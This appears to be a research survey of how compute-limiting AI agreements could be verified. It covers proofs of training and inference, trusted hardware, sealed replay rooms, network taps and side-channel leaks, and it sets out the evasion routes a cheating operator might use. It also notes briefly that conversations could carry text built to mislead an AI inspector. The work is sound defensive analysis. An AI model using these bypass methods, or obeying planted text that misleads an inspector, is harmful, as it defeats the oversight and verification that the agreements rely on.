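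FlashProve's roughly hundredfold overhead brings the total back to the 2 gigabytes of the first calculation. The original conclusion, that sampling makes proofs practical, therefore seems right for today's best whole-number systems, although the calculation that first supported it was wrong. It is not yet right for proofs of exact chip arithmetic. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, but longer texts don't seem to be a fundamental obstacle, since Sable took only 4.3 times as long for 16,384 tokens as for 4,096.

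### Proving training

A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update for each of a run's many thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, the same chips would need 125,000 years to prove a three-month run.

The systems built so far either handle only tiny models or cover little of the training. Kaizen, which proves complete training steps, takes about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds for one step of low-rank fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

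Liang and colleagues' scheme checks the finished model instead of the training steps. The developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. They estimate that proving this would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up separate measurements of each type of operation on made-up numbers. The scheme suits a developer who wants to prove that its model is good. But under an agreement that limits AI capabilities, a developer would want a low score and could get one by committing to a weaker model than its best. The score also doesn't show how many chips the developer used or what data it trained on.

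### A record that an auditor can sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to prove facts about a whole frontier training run while adding 2% to 10% to its cost. Nobody has built the system. The design relies on Merkle trees, which let someone commit to a huge amount of data and later reveal any small part of it. The trainer hashes each piece of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To show that one piece out of a billion was part of the committed data, the trainer supplies that piece and about 30 other hashes.

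Before training starts, the trainer publishes

commitment = H(H(specification), root(data), root(starting weights)).

The specification lists every operation in a training step, and the auditor sees only its hash. The auditor picks some training examples at random. The trainer runs one full step on them and gives a first proof that the step followed the specification, which links the specification to work done on real chips.

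During training, the chips hash six tables of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the roots in an unbroken chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines. Without the taps, the trainer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place. The trainer also keeps recent copies of the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, one copy takes up 810 gigabytes, and copies from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

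Once a stretch of the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, tables and numbers the trainer has to prove. The trainer repeats each selected step on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program. The program checks each selected number against the published roots and, if the number crossed the network, against the tap's record as well.

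To check one number in a product of two tables, the proof program has to multiply only one row by one column, in the same order and with the same rounding as the chip. Each rounded number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all whole numbers, so the program can describe the rounding as a set of whole-number equations. The paper estimates about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. If the program checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers per table, a trainer who has falsified at least 1% of the table has at most a one in 10²⁰ chance of escaping detection.

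The proofs can also include a running total of the arithmetic in the specification. A trainer could promise at the start to stay below 10²⁵ operations, and a proof would fail as soon as the total exceeded that limit.

### Where the 2% to 10% comes from

| Source of the cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every step exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
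| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Proving the sampled steps | 0.33% | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Total for Llama 3.1 405B | About 2–10% | Estimate |

The proofs are a small part of the total cost because they cover so little of the run. Proving a sample of the numbers in one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. In the paper's example, a run costs $100 million and has 100,000 steps, so an average step costs $1,000 and the proof costs 14 times as much. The auditor would ask for only ten such proofs, plus about 10,600 smaller ones, for a total of $326,000.

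The estimate therefore doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues' 500,000-fold figure, which is the overhead of proving the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave nearly all of the run unproved and rely on the trainer not knowing which parts the auditor will pick. That uncertainty would probably deter a covert adversary.

Making each step repeatable adds the largest overhead, and this is the only overhead in the table based on a direct measurement. Forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order slowed the test run by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The overhead roughly doubled each time the text length doubled, so a run with longer texts could slow down by more than the estimate allows. Thinking Machines' figure of 5% for its production training falls within the measured range.

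The test also divided the model among its chips in only one way. Frontier runs usually split the individual tables across the chips inside a machine too, and those chips must then add up their partial results in every layer. The usable setting that made these sums repeatable cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step. They expect much of the delay to overlap with other work, and they hope to remove it with a custom program.

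The table's hashing estimate of 0.5% to 1.5% also assumes an improvement, in this case an optimised program. The test program slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%. The proving estimate depends on two guesses, that each operation takes 90 equations and that each chip handles a million equations per second. If the first guess were off by a factor of two, the proving estimate would be too, but the total would hardly change.

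### What the training design leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for developing special verification chips. That estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. Researchers would have to build a tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second and prove its design correct. They would also have to work out which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in a table, since the standard communication software doesn't keep a fixed format.

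The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass with exact chip arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. According to the paper, the whole protocol would need a new design if there is a fundamental obstacle to this. The estimate of 36 months seems optimistic to me, because no one has yet demonstrated the system's central part at even a hundred-thousandth of the final scale.

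The design also covers only dense pretraining, in which every token passes through all of the model's weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, the trainer would also have to commit to which weights each token passes through. The design doesn't cover runs spread over several data centres or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data and the proof would have to cover how it did so. The paper treats all of these as extensions that wouldn't change the basic design, but together they make up much of what AI companies do today.

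The taps don't record traffic inside a machine, so a trainer with spare chips could prove its declared run while running small undeclared jobs on single machines.

Honest trainers would fail some checks because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation. At that rate, a run that takes 10 million chip-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 such errors. The paper leaves open how an auditor could distinguish these errors from deliberate changes disguised as faults.

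### Proofs of false statements

A proof system checks a list of equations, often called a circuit, that is supposed to describe the computation. If the programmers leave out an equation, a prover can prove a false claim, and the proof will look the same as a valid one.

Division is an easy place to make this mistake. Suppose the prover claims to have divided 17 by 5, with result *q* and remainder *r*. The obvious equation is

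17 = 5 × *q* + *r*.

The correct answer, *q* = 3 and *r* = 2, satisfies it, but so does *q* = 1 and *r* = 12. The circuit must therefore also require that 0 ≤ *r* < 5. Language models divide and round billions of times per answer, and one missing condition could let a cheater change the results at will. Programmers have made such mistakes in other zero-knowledge software.

Flaws of this kind are worse for a verifier than most because a false proof leaves nothing to investigate. The masking that protects the prover's secrets also hides the false numbers, whereas a false record in a replay scheme stays on file and can be discovered later. A state could search the published circuit for years and use a flaw only after testing it in private.

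The best defence so far is to have a computer check the mathematics. Anthropic's team used the proof language Lean to show that FlashProve's protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights hidden. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. But as Help Net Security reports, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running software all describe the same system. Someone still has to check that the Lean statements mean what the two sides think they mean. The Lean work gives no guarantee about the program that produces the proofs. A mistake in that program can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the prover's secrets.

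### Does the architecture stay secret?

Most of these systems hide the weights but not the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect, because the verifier needs to know the circuit that describes the computation. Infobae lists the visible architecture among FlashProve's limitations, and Liang and colleagues assume that both sides know it. This doesn't matter for an open model such as Llama, but a company with a new design may want to protect its architecture as much as its weights, since a rival could copy the idea from a short description.

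To hide the architecture, a system needs one general circuit that can read a private description of any model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues specify such a circuit. The auditor would learn nothing about the model's structure beyond its number of layers and approximate size. FlashProve-Next has a similar goal, but its current version still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models, and Song has put off hiding the differences between architectures.

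Users' conversations need protection too. FlashProve's verifier sees the prompt and the reply, which suits a customer checking its own request but not a foreign government. In an AI agreement, the proof would have to hide the text while showing that it matches the hash a network tap recorded. This should add little computation. A 6,000-token conversation takes up 12 kilobytes, and by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, hashing it inside a proof would take about 1.4 million equations. Proving a single token with a model that uses 17 billion weights would take about a million times as many, if the proof covered every multiplication at 90 equations each.

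Even a perfect proof can leak information through the way the prover delivers it. Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might depend on the weights, and leaves this problem for later versions. Song points out a similar leak in systems that prove a whole-number copy of the model. If the copy sometimes disagrees with the real model, the prover sometimes can't produce a proof, and the verifier can learn something about the hidden numbers from each failure.

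## Whose hardware must be trusted, and what secrets can leak?

Apart from zero-knowledge proofs, the mechanisms that reveal most about a computation also bring the verifier's equipment closest to the prover's secrets.

| Mechanism | What the verifier receives | What its equipment handles |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | Nothing, or a count of bytes | Encrypted traffic |
| Memory wipe | Memory sizes, timed answers about random data, hashes of approved files | Random data |
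| Network tap | Hashes and the times they arrive | Readable or encrypted traffic |
| Replay | Pass or fail for each sampled record | Weights, software and conversations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof and, in most systems, the model's architecture | The proof |

Even the smallest of these disclosures can be useful to a rival. Byte counts would let the verifier estimate how many tokens a site serves, although a device that only enforces a cap doesn't have to report the counts. The arrival times of a tap's hashes also show when a site is busy. In Cankaya's design, the prover may publicly label hashes as belonging to chat answers or file downloads. The verifier can then choose its checks more precisely, but it also learns the site's mix of work.

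The verifier may also want to keep secrets from the prover, such as how sensitive its sensors are or what intelligence led it to pick a particular record.

If the rule concerns the content of the work, some machine has to run the verifier's test on the prover's private data. The prover could build a machine that always reports "pass", and the verifier could build one that copies everything it reads. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem but can't yet handle full-scale work, so for now the two sides need a machine that both can trust.

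### A chip that reports on itself

The AI chip could run the test itself, inside a trusted execution environment, which hides data even from the machine's operator. Gloria Z (2026) explains how this works in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The machine encrypts the data it writes to memory. As it starts, it also hashes each piece of software before running it, and signs the hashes with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A remote verifier can check the signature and learn, for example, that a genuine chip started the approved inference program.

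Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use such environments to offer AI services whose conversations they can't read, and Nvidia's H100 supports these environments too. Customers are therefore paying for much of the development, a large advantage over equipment that only a treaty would need.

Researchers have broken these environments many times. Spectre and Foreshadow exposed protected memory by exploiting the way processors run some instructions early to save time. Plundervolt changed a processor's voltage to cause errors that revealed keys. Manufacturers can patch flaws like these, but they designed the technology mainly to keep out a dishonest administrator. A state that owns the building can open the machine and probe the wires between processor and memory. Gloria Z considers it fairly easy for such an attacker to extract keys this way.

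Work can also go unreported even if nobody breaks the environment. The signed report covers only one virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, and the operator could start a second one beside it. In Gloria Z's example, 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of that capacity went unreported, a cheat could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

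The more basic difficulty is that the verifier must trust the manufacturer. A chip's signature is trusted because AMD, Intel or Nvidia has certified the chip's key, and anyone with access to the company's certifying keys could produce a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. China would have to believe that Nvidia would never do this for an American data centre, even if the US government asked. Chinese authorities already doubt the security of Nvidia's processors, and American proposals to track chips seem to have fuelled those doubts, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

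Security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have open designs, but an inspector still has to establish that the factory followed them. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Trusted execution environments therefore seem better suited to a company's promises to its customers or its own government than to promises between rival states.

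### A jointly inspected processor

Another approach is to leave the AI chip untrusted and put a processor that both sides have inspected between it and the outside world. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), call this the guarantee processor. In their most secure version, it replaces the network card, so everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. It checks the work against agreed rules and reports only the result. It accepts changes to the rules only if enough of the parties named beforehand have approved them.

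A protective case around the hardware that shows signs of any break-in is enough against a prover who fears exposure. A stronger version permanently disables the AI chip when someone opens the case. This could restrain even a state that openly abandons the agreement, whereas such a state could unplug taps and bandwidth limiters.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. Designing the processor into new chips would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to detach.

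FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated on-chip metering, which includes FlexHEG, as still needing research and development because it lacked working prototypes. Ansari also found no published figure for how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through one extra processor.

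A simpler proposal that Ansari describes would put about 10,000 small security blocks inside each chip. Each block would allow a set amount of computation and then stop until it received a new licence. At up to 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. But they would limit only how much a chip computes, so an operator could use the allowance for training as easily as for inference.

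Cankaya advises researchers to give much lower priority to processors that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build such electronics for inspecting warheads, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A guarantee processor that follows a training run at network speed would be far more complicated, so this objection seems strong to me. The objection applies less to a processor that only counts bytes or operations.

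### A replay room with three computers

Cankaya's alternative needs no computer that both sides trust. At least three small clusters stand in a guarded room inside the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Optical splitters give all three the same records. Each cluster repeats the work, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree. This stops the prover's cluster from forcing a false "pass" and the verifier's cluster from adding stolen data to the verdict, because either would make the two clusters' outputs differ.

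The verifier sends in its choice of hashes through a fibre with only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no data can return that way. The prover resends the verdict the same way it resends a tap's hashes, which removes any message hidden in the timing. A splitter lets the verifier check the copy.

Even a single state would struggle to guarantee that a modern AI chip contains nothing malicious, so Cankaya divides the work within each cluster. A small, simple machine keeps the recorded output and passes only the inputs to the fast AI chips. Because the fast chips never receive the recorded output, they can match it only by doing the computation. TrustGuard, an earlier research project, divided the work in a similar way. Its checking device needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a formal proof of correctness looks feasible.

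Arms control offers a precedent for showing inspectors only a verdict. CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, analyses radiation measurements and gives the inspectors a "go" or "no-go".

### How much a slow leak can carry

Suppose the verifier's cluster is malicious and can send out 1,000 bits per second. Stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years. Shorter secrets would leak much sooner. The table also shows a limit of 100 bits per day.

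| Secret | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 100 bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 1 TB | 250 years | 220 million years |
| Low-rank update to that model | 8 GB | 2 years | 1.8 million years |
| A software library | 10 MB | 22 hours | 2,200 years |
| Average prompt on OpenRouter | 11 KB | 90 seconds | 2.4 years |
| One page describing an algorithm | 3 KB | 24 seconds | 8 months |
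| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds | 3 days |

A limit on the leak rate can protect a model's weights while leaving users' conversations and algorithmic secrets exposed. Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits potentially serious, since the verifier's machines handle the prover's data directly. The machines must report their verdict in a fixed format so that variations in wording can't leak data.

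The verifier's cluster can still influence the output by deliberately giving a wrong result, which blocks a verdict. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and wants the two sides to agree on how many they will tolerate. The leak can be larger, because the verifier also learns which check failed. If the cluster can spoil any one of 3,200 checks, its choice conveys nearly 12 bits. Ten spoiled checks convey about 95 bits, over a third of an encryption key. The room could instead report only the number of failures in each batch. With at most ten allowed, that number carries no more than 3.5 bits.

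Answers to the verifier's questions can reveal secrets too. A verifier that could run any program on the records could check whether a prompt mentioned a certain person, so both sides have to approve each program. Agentic Witnessing, an inspection system Cankaya cites, has an AI model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so extracting a full page would take at least 12,000 questions. But a rival could find out with one question whether a company uses a particular training method.

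Operators would also have to decide how many of these rooms to build. If every data centre had one, private records would never leave the building, but each room would be another place where they could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would need a secure way to transport the records there. Cankaya leaves this choice open.

### A replay server that the prover owns

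If the prover owns the replay server and the verifier can't read anything inside it, the prover's secrets are much safer. But the server could keep a copy of each recorded answer and return it instead of redoing the computation. The verifier can check only external properties, such as the server's cables, power use and running time, the size of each input, and whether the output matches the tap's hash.

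Such checks could still be useful if the verifier seals the server before the period it wants to examine. If the server has since received only the recorded inputs, it can't hold a copy of outputs that didn't exist when it was sealed. To produce the right output, it must have computed it from those inputs and the program already inside. The verifier could check Reuter and colleagues' compartmentalisation this way without anyone outside the prover's organisation reading the program or the conversation.

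This arrangement depends on the seal, because a hidden radio receiver could deliver a recorded answer in seconds. The verifier would have to inspect the server and its room closely, which is easier for one or two racks than for a whole data centre. The arrangement also can't enforce rules about what users may do with a model, because someone or something has to read a conversation to know whether it breaks a rule.

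### Signals that go around the cables

Bandwidth limits, wipes, taps and sealed servers depend on no data travelling by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possible routes and proposes ways to block them. The table gives example data rates for each route with no defenses in place. Most of the rates come from experiments, but the higher figure for power cables is based on ordinary power-line modems.

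| Route | Example rate | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from memory chips | 100 kilobits per second through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kilobits per second over 0.7 metres | Metal sheets, jamming |
| Vibration in metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps, vibration absorbers |
| Power cables | 1 kilobit per second with software alone, several megabits with hidden hardware | Filters, added noise |
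| Cooling water | 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water | Water falls through air into an open tank |

The defences rely on a basic result of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. The greatest number of bits per second that a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A band one billion hertz wide can carry no more than 1,000 bits per second if the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Enclosures and filters weaken the signal, while jammers add noise.

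The verifier's sensors can still detect signals despite this noise, because the verifier generates it and can either subtract it from the sensor readings or switch the jammer off at moments the prover can't predict. The prover doesn't know the noise, so it can't remove it. Sending a stronger signal would help the prover's receiver but would also make the signal easier for the verifier to detect. Inspectors would look for hidden antennas and ultrasonic devices, and might take a few racks apart completely.

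With all these layers, MIRI expects a leak of at most a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, sending one 27-gigabyte compressed training update would take about 500 days. The same leak could instead carry about 300 tokens per second. If eight racks each produce 720,000 tokens per second and share one leak, that is about 0.005% of their output. This is half the limit of 0.01% that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests for hindering reinforcement learning. If every rack leaked at that rate separately, the share would be 0.04%, which is above the limit.

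The same leak of 5 kilobits per second would be unacceptable around a replay room with verifier-built computers, because a page describing a secret algorithm would get out in about five seconds. The room therefore needs much stricter protection than the data centre around it. Cankaya thinks this is practical because the room may hold only about three racks.

The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Power filters are probably the largest and least certain expense, since manufacturers now assemble high-security filters mostly by hand. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks could destroy up to $40 million of equipment.

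These figures come from a three-week study. Nobody has built the whole set of defences or let an independent team attack it. The individual methods rest on well-understood physics, but the estimate of total leakage assumes the verifier has thought of every way information could leak.

### What is in use in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, released for general use in May (NVIDIA, 2026), is the closest thing to chip verification in wide commercial use. Operators install a small open-source program on their servers, and it sends data about each chip's health, power use and workload to Nvidia's cloud service. On newer chips, it can also provide an attestation, a signed statement that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware (the chip's low-level control software). According to Converge Digest, this check relies on Nvidia's own certificates, so a foreign government would have to trust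 Nvidia.

A server at a known place can establish a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia's version uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, the technology behind trusted execution environments.

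For most of 2026, using the software was voluntary. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control programmes and require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*). The providers would use it to show US government auditors which chips they have and where.

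Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how the audits will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as two H100s, they would provide only about 1% of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

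Fleet Intelligence doesn't show what the chips compute, since a chip with approved firmware can run a training program as well as a chatbot. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software measures how busy the chips are and how well the links between machines perform. These data could help distinguish training from inference, but the software runs on the operator's own servers, so a hostile operator could feed it false readings. Nvidia also can't use it to switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country.

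The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require location checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply.

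By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final version, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, though it has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

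The Chip Security Act would help the United States find smuggled American chips, but it would not give anyone the power to disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

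## How would the mechanisms work together, and what would they miss?

Three published designs combine the mechanisms in different ways. Plan A uses several at once to keep data centres that serve customers from training models. Operators would remove the backend network, cap the frontend network, wipe the racks' memory regularly, and let the verifier replay a sample of the recorded traffic against a list of approved models and software. Plan A includes the wipes in case chips spend some of their time on undeclared work and the results leave through hidden channels. If replay verified every byte that left a rack, it wouldn't matter what the rack held in memory.

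Research sites would get no such privacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that these sites would publish their training methods and live logs of their activity. He prefers this to monthly audits, which would give a cheater a month to work between visits.

In Cankaya's design, taps provide the main evidence and nothing slows the chips. The prover records everything, and the verifier checks random samples later in a sealed room. Wipes are a supporting measure, and zero-knowledge proofs would replace the room if they became practical. The design has to enforce much finer rules than a ban on training. For example, an agreement might forbid using an approved model for fraud or covert influence campaigns.

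Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses features built into AI chips, two use outside devices (network taps and sensors that measure things like power), and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and spies. Each layer, fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own. The designs are partly compatible, since the Secure Gateway Device specified in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) is meant to achieve one of Baker and colleagues' subgoals.

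### One day under Cankaya's design

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a contract. The prompt reaches a group of 256 chips whose only permitted outside connection runs through a tap. The tap can't detect where the prompt begins or ends. It hashes a stream of bytes that also contains other users' answers, file transfers and the operator's commands.

Both sides receive the hashes. The prover stores the readable traffic and adds an entry to its manifest, a list of claims about what each run of hashes contains. The entry includes the details needed for replay, such as the batch size.

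At 385,000 tokens per second and 600 tokens per answer, the group produces about 55 million answers by the next morning. The verifier picks 3,000 at random, enough for a 95% chance of catching a prover who has falsified one answer in a thousand. The answer about the contract has roughly a 1 in 18,000 chance of being picked.

If it is, the prover sends the prompt, the answer and the manifest entry into the sealed room. Each of the three clusters there reassembles the answer from its packets, checks the hashes and repeats the computation. The clusters then run screening programs to decide whether the model was approved, whether the work was inference, and whether the conversation involved a forbidden use. If they agree that nothing is wrong, the report can be just the hashes the verifier asked about.

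The prover fails outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. If replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the manifest may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the chips may have been doing something else. They also investigate if the clusters' results differ, and in that case no report leaves the room.

Switching off the tap wouldn't help a cheat, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The verifier can also screen old records again with better software for as long as the prover must keep them, so a cheat has to fool future programs too.

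### Where one mechanism covers for another

| How the prover cheats | What this gets past | What could still catch or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with rare, compressed updates | Bandwidth cap | Replay, frequent wipes |
| Runs undeclared work on spare chip time | Replay of declared work | Wipes, accounting for chip time |
| Hides data in a model's choice of words | Bandwidth cap, tap | Exact replay |
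| Keeps data on a disk through a wipe | Memory wipe | Bandwidth cap, replay |
| Exploits a missing equation in a proof | Zero-knowledge proof | Replay of stored records |
| Produces training attempts with an approved model | All four mechanisms | Rules about who may receive the outputs |
| Runs a hidden cable out of the rack | Cap, wipe, tap and replay | Inspections, cameras, sensors |

Any design based on taps and replay can miss work done in spare chip time. Suppose a rack can produce 720,000 tokens per second, but its records account for only 500,000. The other 30% of its capacity may be idle or training a model. Cankaya suggests simulating how busy the chips and memory must have been and comparing the result with what the rack produced. samdorey cites the same gap as a reason to use memory wipes, which help show that the list of declared work is complete.

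Demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day, so even honest operators will have idle chips. The verifier could require those chips to run a dummy calculation that it can check, though this would use some electricity. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes accounting for more than 95% of computation this way or through tests of memory. It estimates that these checks, combined with memory wipes every few minutes and stricter replay, could probably gain governments at least a year if they acted early enough.

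Hidden cables are the most serious weakness the mechanisms share. Suppose three mechanisms each miss a violation 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if one hidden cable bypasses all three, and inspectors overlook such cables 5% of the time, cheating succeeds 50 times as often. Adding another mechanism that the same cable bypasses wouldn't help.

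A power meter or a whistleblower doesn't depend on the tap cables, which is a good argument for Baker and colleagues' mixture of layers. Cankaya's design instead requires constant monitoring of the cables, the building's perimeter, and everyone who enters. Inspectors would also take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory.

### When an honest site fails a check

Chips sometimes make silent errors, perhaps once in 10,000 hours by the more pessimistic estimate in Peigné-Lefebvre et al. A chip producing 10,000 tokens per second would write about 600 million answers in that time. If one error spoils a batch of 64 answers, about one answer in nine million is wrong. A verifier who checks 3,000 answers a day would find one every eight or nine years.

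Random chip errors are therefore a weak explanation for a failed exact replay. Ordinary mistakes are more likely. An unrecorded software update or a wrong batch size in the manifest could make thousands of honest records fail at once. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before relying on it, so that they know which false alarms are common and what causes them. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

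Cankaya leaves open how an investigation would work. It would make sense to start with the steps that reveal the least. The clusters could first repeat the check to rule out a fault in the room itself. The verifier could then draw more records from the same chip and the same software version. A broken chip should give wrong results whichever user it serves, and a software bug should appear wherever that version runs. Smuggled data need not follow either pattern. If the cause remained unclear, inspectors could test the chip or ask the prover to reveal the records.

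A cheater could disguise a violation as a bug, so the two sides would need to work out how much data the failed records could have carried, since a few kilobytes might not matter but many gigabytes would. The investigation also needs a deadline, because a training run can be finished in three months.

### Rules too fine to measure, and work too awkward to replay

Some useful rules are coarse, so Cankaya's objection that coarse measurements can't enforce detailed rules, such as a list of approved models, doesn't apply to every agreement. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could start by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training, and expects this to be relatively easy to enforce. The United Nations brief lists the split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify in 2025 or soon after.

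Recording every forward pass also doesn't determine what counts as a violation. Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that reads a record and gives a verdict with reasons. Their demonstration used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference. Deciding whether a conversation about chemistry breaks a rule takes more judgement, and the conversation could contain instructions designed to mislead the inspector.

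Another objection is that exact replay would burden everyone who uses powerful chips, including people who don't work on language models. Scientists run weather and chemistry simulations on the same hardware, often with software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. If the rules slowed this work or forced scientists to rewrite their programs, they would look for machines outside the verification system.

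The burden of making training repeatable looks small for AI companies, since some already do it with an overhead of around 5%. It could be much larger for a laboratory with old code and few programmers. Scientific sites could be exempted, but if 1% of the world's chips were exempt and a cheat could use them freely, they would provide ten times as much computing power as the 0.1% of hidden chips in Plan A's optimistic case. Exempt sites would therefore need some other check, such as an inspector approving each large job.

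### Chips that nobody declared

The four mechanisms work only where somebody has installed them, so they would miss hidden data centres. Cankaya treats finding those as a separate and largely political problem. Plan A would start by tracking new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories could follow each new chip to an approved data centre. To find older chips, *Introducing Plan A* relies on customer records and on the size of the sites, some of which use as much electricity as a power station produces.

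The accounts have to include broken chips too. If 2% of chips fail each year and nobody inspects the failed ones, a state could report working chips as broken and divert up to 2% of its chips in a year, twenty times the optimistic 0.1%. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips destroyed.

Smuggling causes a different problem, because a government may not know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo imagines a case where China sincerely wants an agreement but cannot account for its smuggled chips, and the United States suspects they are in a secret project. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

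Small devices are a lesser concern. Combining hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one AI chip is very inefficient, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

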